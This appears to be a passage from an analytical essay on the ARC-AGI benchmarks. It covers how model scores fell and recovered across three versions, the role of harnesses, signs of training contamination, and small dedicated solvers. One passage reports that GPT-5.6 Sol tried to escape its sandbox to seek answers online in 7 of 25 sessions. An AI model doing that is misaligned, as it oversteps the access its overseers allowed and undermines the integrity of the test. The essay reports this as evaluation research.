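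The rules allowed the training, and the public training set exists for that purpose. Rythm Garg of OpenAI said that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had not tuned the final model for ARC. He also said that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained o3. Mowshowitz gave o3 credit for needing only about 300 tasks, because earlier leading systems had trained on much larger collections of artificial tasks.

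Still, o3 could have learned more than the format from 300 tasks. They contain many of the operations that Chollet, ARC's designer, favours, such as extending lines, completing symmetrical patterns and moving objects until they touch. In 2019 he worried that the hidden tasks might share concepts with the public ones. If they do, o3 would have practised procedures similar to those that some test puzzles require, and a high score would be weaker evidence that it was doing more than retrieving them. Mitchell wondered whether o3 could do as well without the practice.

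OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks and scored about 57% on those, but ARC Prize counted the missing answers as wrong. At the high setting, it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize excluded that result because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

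OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, though its other public training data probably included some. The drop from 75.7% cannot be attributed entirely to the lack of direct training, because the model had changed in other ways too. OpenAI confirmed that it was different from the December model, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The released model accepted images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute.

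The 53% is more useful as a minimum. A model without deliberate ARC training, and without anything like 1,024 samples, still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. It also scored well above 30%, which was roughly the highest ARC Prize had seen from typical models using a single chain of thought. Direct practice may have added many points to the December score, but exposure to ARC cannot explain most of the rise since GPT-4o unless indirect exposure helped nearly as much as direct practice.

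In New Scientist's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that too little was known about how o1 and o3 worked. Noam Brown of OpenAI thought people were reading too much into the ARC scores. He said AI researchers had a long history of treating a benchmark as a test of superintelligence and then being disappointed by the model that beat it.

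Mitchell's main question was whether o3 had learned abstractions that it could use elsewhere. She recalled a DeepMind network that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. When other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played far worse. It had apparently learned which action to take for each arrangement of pixels, without learning a general concept of a paddle or a ball. The December test could not show whether o3 had a similar weakness, because it did not include altered versions of puzzles that o3 had solved.

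### The puzzles o3 failed

With 1,024 samples, o3 still failed 34 of the 400 public tasks, including some that are easy for people. In one that ARC Prize published, the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar looked for a pattern in the failures by sorting the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model whose limit moves past that size will solve many more of them, even if it has become no better at finding rules.

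People's success rate did not depend on grid size in an earlier study that gave each task to about ten online workers on average. o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest ones.

The format is part of the explanation. A person sees a grid as a picture, but o3 received it as rows of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. The answer can run to 1,800 tokens, and a single misplaced digit makes it wrong. Bober-Irizar thought that in several failures o3 clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or left out a row. Earlier models had also done up to twice as well when he and his collaborators let them try each puzzle by columns as well as by rows.

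He then tested the effect of size directly. He took 39 public tasks that o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had solved on the first try, and duplicated every row and column. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged tasks. Some of the failures would have occurred without enlargement, because the model's answers vary between attempts. In an earlier repeat test of 57 tasks it had already solved, o1-mini solved only these 39. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another repeat, so the enlargement caused most of the failures.

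Bober-Irizar had no access to o3, so his result for o1-mini may not apply to it. Duplicating cells can also change a rule slightly, for example from moving an object one cell to moving it two, although he judged the two versions about equally difficult. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later proposed a similar explanation for models that can process images. They argue that these models do worse than people on ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misperceive the puzzles, and only secondarily because they are weak at inferring rules.

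If this explanation is right, the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% came partly from handling large grids of digits better, which o3 certainly did, and may also have come from finding rules better. GPT-4o's low score would then be weaker evidence that it couldn't reason than ARC Prize had thought. Older models may already have had some of the ability that looked like a breakthrough in December 2024, on puzzles small enough for them to process.

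### Which explanations the result weakens

The result counts most heavily against the retrieval-only account, under which o3 should have failed as GPT-4o did. Defenders of that account would have to suppose that the public ARC tasks included close matches for most of the hidden ones. This is possible, since the effect of the 300 training tasks is undisclosed, but it is less plausible given that a model without direct ARC training scored 53%.

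Solving the easier half of the benchmark adds little to this case, because brute-force programs had already scored up to 50%. By December 2024, an ensemble of specialised competition entries had reached 81% on the private set. Search over familiar operations can therefore solve much of ARC-AGI-1, which makes it easier to explain o3's result by retrieval plus search.

The extra 11.8 points o3 gained from 1,024 samples are weaker evidence against retrieval than the three o1 scores. If the software took a vote among the samples, the larger run mainly averaged out errors, which could also help a system that only retrieves. The o1 scores rose from 20.5% to 35% as the model wrote longer texts, as one would expect if it used the extra length to try out rules and correct mistakes.

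The test does not favour constructing new ideas over retrieval plus search. A language model's training data contains all the basic concepts that ARC requires, so a solution can be a new combination of familiar parts. Outsiders also could not check whether o3 had used a step that its base model could not produce, because OpenAI had not disclosed which base model it used.

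## Why did scores collapse on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and why did they recover?

In March 2025, three months after o3's result, ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The o3 model that OpenAI sold to customers scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, the best model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores rose faster on ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles. No model reached 1% in March 2026, and one scored 99.9% in September. Whether the falls support the retrieval-only account, and whether the recoveries refute it, depends on what made the scores change.

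### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in the first version of the benchmark. Brute-force search could solve about half of its private tasks, so those tasks rewarded computing power. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave entrants a small clue about which methods worked on them.

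The second version keeps the coloured grids and demonstration pairs, but its tasks have larger grids, more objects and more interacting rules. In one published task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each one into its matching hole. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines whether the shape goes to the left or the right. Some tasks define their own symbols, such as a rectangle whose number of holes shows which shapes should take its colour. The earlier invented puzzle with falling cells would be this kind of task if a corner cell's colour determined which way the others fell and each cell that landed changed where the next one stopped.

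Reviewers compared all the candidate tasks and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two of them. A model that had stored the exact program for one task should therefore gain little on the rest.

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each correct task. At least two people solved every task in the final test sets, and about 75% of attempts at those tasks succeeded. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore describes the group, and a typical person would score lower. It is also partly a result of selection, since the foundation dropped tasks that fewer than two people could solve. Participants' jobs, programming experience and mathematical background made no clear difference to their results. They took 2.7 minutes per task on average, but the foundation's later technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026),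 gives about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a task from the first version.

### Why o3 fell from 53% to 3%

In mid-May 2025, the top score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues report that score for both o3 and the smaller o3-mini, although o3 was 18.5 points ahead on ARC-AGI-1. A program-search entry from the 2020 competition got 1.6%. The test had 120 semi-private tasks, so 3% is three or four tasks, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. More effort did not obviously help. ARC Prize reported that o3, at its highest setting, returned answers to only 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one right.

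A model may score near zero because it lacks an ability, or because each task requires using that ability many times in a row. Suppose solving one ARC-AGI-2 task were like solving five ARC-AGI-1 tasks without a mistake. A model that solves 53% of ARC-AGI-1 would then solve 0.53⁵, or 4.2%, of ARC-AGI-2, which is close to o3's 3.0%.

Five is simply the number that fits, and real tasks vary a good deal. But the same calculation also works for much later models, using the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page:

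| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Fifth power of that score | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium (2025) | 53.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 4.4% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 59.7% | 61.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

Between June and November 2026, the foundation listed 37 models with scores on both versions. The calculated figure is within ten points of the real one for 35 of them, and Kimi K3 is one of the two exceptions.

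If this is roughly right, o3's score collapsed because ARC-AGI-2 magnified its unreliability, not because it lacked a separate ability altogether. The recovery may be the same effect in reverse. An improvement from 90% to 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to a much larger one on ARC-AGI-2, from about 60% to over 90%. Reliability may not explain everything, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better than o3 on ARC-AGI-2 with almost the same score on ARC-AGI-1. That gap is about nine tasks, however, and could come from practice on the newer puzzles. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why models became more reliable.

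### The recovery and its price

By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize's review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54%, at $31 per task, by adding a harness, which is software that runs around a model.

ARC Prize calls Poetiq's harness a refinement loop. In a typical loop, the software collects many candidate solutions from the model, checks them, and uses the results to guide the next round, until a candidate reproduces all the demonstration pairs. The design resembles Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, with the demonstration pairs as the verifier. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

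The harness multiplied the cost of Gemini 3 Pro by about 38, or 5.3 doublings, and each doubling added about 4.4 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 gained about 1.6 points per doubling. The comparison is unfair to o3, which started much closer to the maximum score, but it fits the idea that checking candidate answers gets more out of extra computation than voting on them. The model's weights did not change, so 23 of the 54 points came from the harness's loop and the money spent on running it.

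The later gains did not need such a harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on 9 July. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on 24 July, at slightly higher cost than the earlier leaders, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The highest verified score since then is 95.8%, which GPT-6.2 reached on 17 November.

Test-time compute cannot explain most of this second stage. Opus 5 scored 88.3% at its high effort setting and 90.4% at its maximum, so the extra effort added about two points. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay, describes the cost per task of GPT-5.6's scores above 90% as negligible. The models had become better at the puzzles. Developers could have achieved this by improving the models' general reasoning or by training them on material much closer to the test.

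### The colour code

ARC Prize found evidence of such material when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software gives a model each grid as rows of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its working text, Deep Think called the target "Green (3)" and the pattern "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

The assignment of colours to digits is arbitrary, so the model could not have worked it out from the digits. Someone matching the ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both of these right once in 90 tries on average. ARC Prize concluded that the training data must represent ARC well enough for the model to recognise the format from its structure alone.

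This proves that the model was familiar with ARC, but not that it had seen the hidden tasks or that Google deliberately trained it on ARC. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and anyone who reads about them will come across the colours. The foundation said it could not tell whether the exposure was incidental or intentional, or how much it helped. Shuffling the digits at random would be a useful control, because it would break the link with the familiar colours while leaving almost every rule intact. Kambhampati's group did much the same when it renamed the actions in Blocksworld.

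Familiarity with the tasks could raise scores even if no hidden task leaked. To make scores comparable, ARC Prize sorted its tasks so that people found the public and private test sets equally hard, to within one percentage point. But this means that a company training on the public tasks and on artificial puzzles like them is practising for very similar hidden ones. ARC Prize calls the result a new kind of overfitting, in which a model learns what the tasks are like without memorising the answers. The foundation believed this was happening on both versions, though it also credited the models with real progress.

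Leakage of the semi-private tasks is a weaker explanation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition, whose program ran offline, scored 91.25% on the fully private set. It also mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A network that small cannot have had much general knowledge to reason with, yet its score is close to Claude Opus 4.5's in late 2025. Specialised training is therefore enough to explain a middling ARC-AGI-2 score. The large models may have got theirs another way, but we can't rule out specialised training from the score alone.

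In March 2026, ARC Prize changed the format and tested the same models again, which is one way to separate broad ability from practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games. At each step, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. It isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels of a game require a deeper understanding of its rules. The only prior knowledge the games require is the basic concepts used in the earlier puzzles.

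The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that the model completes, the score is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 100 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can write any amount of working text between moves. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions penalizes models that try everything until something works.

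Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model completes the first level in as many actions as the human, completes the second in twice as many and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 25%, so a model can score low even when it completes most of a game's levels.

People do not score 100% on this scale either. The foundation says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline player would get that score. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline set by the second-best player of ten.

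When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok-4.20 zero. The Decoder also describes a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-written harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grid and issue commands well enough to play, and the 0% suggests that much of the skill came from the people who wrote the harness.

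ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models mistook new games for known ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and did not work out how the new games behaved. One would expect these errors from "memorize, fetch, apply" when a model has memorized nothing suitable. The models fetched the most similar game they knew and kept applying it after the evidence contradicted it.

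### The reasoning that the test software discarded

Scores then rose to 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and, on 9 July, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. They give their explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

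ARC Prize's software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

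This 38.3% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored come from different games, though some press coverage compared them. OpenAI used the public set, which seems to be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on it under the official software, compared with 7.8% on the semi-private set.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but thought it fair to use general settings available to every customer. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs.

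ARC Prize now publishes two results for a model where it can. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. A second one, the provider adapter, preserves the working text between requests and compresses long histories. The table combines the foundation's figures with those that Faisal reports from its results of 4 December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
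|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games, OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads unless the harness lets GPT-6.2 Astra keep its reasoning, in which case Astra leads.

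ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less, contrary to the usual pattern, because more thought per move led to fewer moves. With the adapter, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points above its best result in the standard harness, so memory mattered more than the amount of deliberation.

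TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the harness changed as well as the model. The fair comparison uses the standard harness, under which Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. That 55-point rise in under two months must come from the model. The harness explains part of the low starting point and most of the 37 points between 62.7% and 99.9%.

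### Letting the model write programs

Other researchers raised scores on the public games by letting existing models write code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a language model work like a physicist. The model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it where its predictions fail, and then uses it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%. These scores were partly helped by the procedure, which replayed any game with a score below 80 using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

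Schema is almost a textbook case of retrieval plus search. The language model proposes rules, checking them against the record of past moves reveals wrong ones, and ordinary search finds the route to the goal. A rule that fits the record may still be wrong, since a mechanism that has not yet come up could contradict it, but the record gives the model much more feedback than the few demonstration pairs of an ARC puzzle.

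*Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a coding environment without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of the game. He did not tell it to write any tools, but it wrote 269 programs totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote code to pick out the objects in the grid for all 25 public games, a search function for 23 of them and a working simulator of the game for nine. It scored 96.2% at a total cost of $540.

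GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same environment and needed about three times as many moves. It tried to get out of the sandbox to look for answers online in 7 of its 25 sessions, whereas Opus 5 never did. Without the sandbox, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's score might have come from solutions it found online.

Zeng and colleagues designed the method of writing a model of the game and testing it, and made the language models use it. A few weeks later, in Berman's experiment, Opus 5 used much the same method without being asked. Since the harness didn't supply the idea, it must have come from what Opus 5 had learned in training, which could have been general programming practice or practice on games of this type.

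### Practice on games, or a broader gain?

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. But Anthropic, which has not explained the gain, developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, unlike its earlier models. It could therefore have trained the model on similar games and rewarded it for exploring and discovering rules.

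Guanghan Ning investigated this with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games he maintains. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from this genre of games, though his test could not identify what data Anthropic had used.

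Opus 5 tied with Kimi K3 even though it did much better on ARC's own puzzles, scoring 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 to Kimi K3's 60.4%. If both tests measured the same general ability, a model that led by 30 points on one should have had at least a small lead on the other.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on one unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing it by a wide margin overall. He added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Their positions are close, since both accept some broad gain. The gap between the two improvements suggests that a good part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was specific to games like ARC's. Estimating how large a part would require results on many more unfamiliar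 games.

Opus 5's quick reading of the conventional puzzle also shows a weakness in counting actions. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns, but a player who recognises the type of game needs less exploration and so scores higher. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It may learn faster than people do, or it may have already known more about how such games tend to work. The human testers had never seen the games, but nobody knows how many similar ones Astra was trained on.

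Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can also have very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Whatever raised Inkling 2 Small's score on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 helped it little in the games of ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness may explain part of the roughly 28-fold gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning only tripled its score.

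### What a fall and a fast recovery imply

Neither fall was as strong evidence for the retrieval-only account as it seemed. When almost every model scores between zero and 3%, the scores cannot distinguish a model with no relevant ability from one that makes a mistake somewhere in every long task. On ARC-AGI-3, the software also deleted the models' reasoning, which would hurt a good reasoner at least as much as a poor one. The attempts in which models mistook a new game for Tetris are better evidence of retrieval than the scores, because they show what went wrong.

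The recoveries are strong evidence against the retrieval-only account. A model that can only fetch one stored procedure per problem would have needed a close match for nearly every hidden task. Companies can generate millions of artificial puzzles, but the number of possible rule combinations grows faster. With 50 basic operations, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five, even before choosing which objects each operation applies to. Learning the 50 operations and a way to combine and test them is far easier, and a model that does so is already searching.

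The speed of the recoveries is weaker evidence of why they happened. Models took five years to pass 85% on the first version, about 15 months on the second and just over five months on the third. Recoveries should get faster if models are gaining broad ability, because each new model would start closer to solving an unfamiliar test. But they should also get faster if companies are training on each new format and getting quicker at it, especially now that the major laboratories report ARC scores at their launches.

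They differ over models whose developers finished training before the format was known. The most important evidence here is that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games with the Schema harness. The Decoder's account implies that Anthropic developed both models before the release in March. If so, the models already had most of the ability that the games require, and practice on the format cannot be the main reason for it. This evidence is imperfect, because ARC Prize had shown an early version of the games in the summer of 2025, and people who had studied the benchmark designed the harness. Still, the result is hard to explain if the models could only draw on stored solutions to similar games.

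The explanation that models combine retrieval with search fits both the falls in scores and the recoveries. It predicts lower scores when tasks need longer combinations, large gains from better memory and checking, and smaller gains where the rules combine in ways that training did not cover, as on Witness. But some of this fit is weak evidence, because the explanation would have fitted a slow recovery nearly as well.

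These results give little support to the hypothesis that models construct new ideas. The near-zero scores at launch count slightly against it, at least for the models of early 2026, since a model that could build a missing concept should have managed some of the games despite thin coverage in training. The later scores add little support because neither test requires a concept missing from training. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The equation for a reflection, which surprised the researchers who watched Opus 5 play, is school mathematics that the model applied to a grid of coloured cells nobody had explained.

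## Does a correct ARC answer show that the model found the intended rule?

A solver can produce a correct ARC grid using a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend, or without any rule that it could put into words. Some researchers have built programs that can do nothing but solve ARC puzzles, to find out how far a system can get without general reasoning. Others have asked large models to write down the rule behind each grid, then compared the model's rule with the designer's.

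### Solvers that only do ARC

Between 2020 and 2022, most ARC solvers contained no neural network. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes the usual method as exhaustive enumeration of short programs. This brute-force search could solve up to half of ARC-AGI-1. Researchers later tested the first-place Kaggle entry on ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easy puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports scores of 52% for the Kaggle program, 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people. Researchers did not take the program's higher score as evidence that it was a better general reasoner than GPT-4.

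Many of the newer narrow solvers are small neural networks. Chollet and colleagues describe two that won prizes in 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and keeps a draft answer alongside a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle, and trains on that puzzle alone. It spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has to use whatever the grids have in common. That description also supplies the missing output.

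In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot as an experiment in AI without neural networks. AlexNot also looks for compression. It evolves a population of programs, favours those that are both short and accurate, and needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
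| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | 20%, public | 4%, set not named |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | 45%, public | 8%, public |
| Cognizant's network, 75 million parameters | about 76%, public | about 17%, set not named |
| AlexNot, no neural network | not reported | 13.3%, public |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | not reported | 24.03%, private |
| Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | not reported | 91.25%, private |

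Public and private scores are not comparable, because developers can adjust a design until it does well on the public puzzles. Case and Danger say AlexNot's public score roughly matches the top three private scores of 2025, but AlexNot might do worse on puzzles its designers could not inspect.

The third network in the table comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for marking rows and boundaries. Each cell comes with its coordinates, so the network does not have to infer which cells touch from a string of digits. Training it to predict four tokens ahead instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%. The training data included the demonstration pairs of the public evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test inputs.

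Training and testing took a little over four hours on one GPU. On the same public set, o3 had scored 82.8% with 6 samples per task. The network, which can only fill in coloured grids, came within seven points of that score. Cognizant points out that frontier models have far broader abilities, so the similar scores don't make the systems equivalent.

### Training during the test

The most successful small solvers use test-time training, which means adjusting a network's parameters on the puzzle it is about to solve. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects team did this in 2024, when it scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set. NVARC follows the same design.

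The developers first train a language model to write grids as text. NVARC's model had at most 4 billion parameters and was trained on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of the same puzzles. During the contest, the software makes practice puzzles from each new puzzle. In one version of the method, it hides the output of one demonstration pair, and the model has to predict it from the other pairs. A puzzle with three pairs gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting them in all eight ways gives 24, and ten random recolourings of each give 240. The practice puzzles all have the same rule apart from direction and colour. NVARC trains a small add-on to the network for each new puzzle and leaves the main parameters unchanged.

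The adjusted model then writes its answer to the test input cell by cell. Where several colours are plausible, the software follows each of them, dropping any partial grid whose probability falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, at most ten complete grids can remain, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

Finally, the software ranks the surviving grids by the probabilities the model assigns them when the puzzle is shown in different orientations. Suppose grid A has a probability of 60% in the original orientation but 10% and 5% in two rotated versions, while grid B has 30%, 40% and 35%. Multiplying these gives 0.003 for A and 0.042 for B, so B ranks higher. An answer that depends on the order in which the model reads the cells will usually rank low.

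The system never states a rule. Chollet and colleagues regard the adjusted parameters as a program for one puzzle, which the training refines. On that reading, test-time training combines retrieval and search, because the network starts with operations it learned earlier and changes them until they reproduce the demonstrations.

### From 24% to 91% offline

The Kaggle contest gives the cleanest scores, because entries run offline on the fully private puzzles. According to Nguyen and Trinh, each entry gets four GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each and at most 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private puzzles within those limits.

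NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, led by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model at 91.25%. Solving ARC-AGI-2 no longer takes a frontier model or a large budget.

Scoring well in the contest may still take a fairly general model. In 2025 its hardware favoured small networks built for ARC, but by late 2026 it could also run general reasoning models. Nguyen and Trinh made a 125-billion-parameter model fit by removing the parts it used least on this kind of material. It scored 56.67% on the semi-private set using a tool for checking programs. The contest limits computation much more tightly than it limits how general a model can be. A 27-billion-parameter model they also tested could write about 21 million tokens in the entire 12 hours, whereas o3 had used 57 million on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in its larger run. A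 winning score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about what narrow programs can do than TRM's or CompressARC's scores.

Nguyen and Trinh also tested which kind of practice helps a small solver. They generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules and made sure that 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration output or swapping one colour, could not solve them. Training NVARC's model on these puzzles did not improve it beyond what real ARC puzzles had achieved. Training on 1,920 records from real puzzles raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. The artificial puzzles looked quite different from ARC's, since their outputs rarely had the same dimensions as their inputs. Even so, the result suggests that the small model benefited more from puzzles in the style of ARC's designers than from general practice at inferring rules.

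Differences of this size need repeated runs to confirm them, because the same model's score varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard and concluded that the combination beats either method alone. Their score is only 2.6 points above the released NVARC model's average, so random variation between runs could explain much of the improvement.

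### A rule that fits by accident

Suppose every input in a puzzle is a row of three coloured cells and every output is a single cell. The first demonstration turns red, yellow, orange into yellow, and the second turns blue, magenta, brown into magenta. A person would probably conclude that the output is the middle cell.

In digits, the two pairs are 2 4 7 → 4 and 1 6 9 → 6. "Take the second-smallest number" fits both pairs too. If the test input is 3 5 8, both rules give 5, which is scored as correct. If the test input is 7 2 4, the intended rule gives 2 and the shortcut gives 4.

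In a random arrangement of three different digits, the second-smallest is in the middle a third of the time. The shortcut would therefore fit three demonstrations by accident once in 27 puzzles, and a solver that tries 100 irrelevant rules with the same odds will find about four that fit. Accidental fits are less likely in most ARC puzzles because their outputs are much larger than one cell, but the more candidate rules a system tries, the more it will find that fit the demonstrations by accident.

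### The rules behind correct grids

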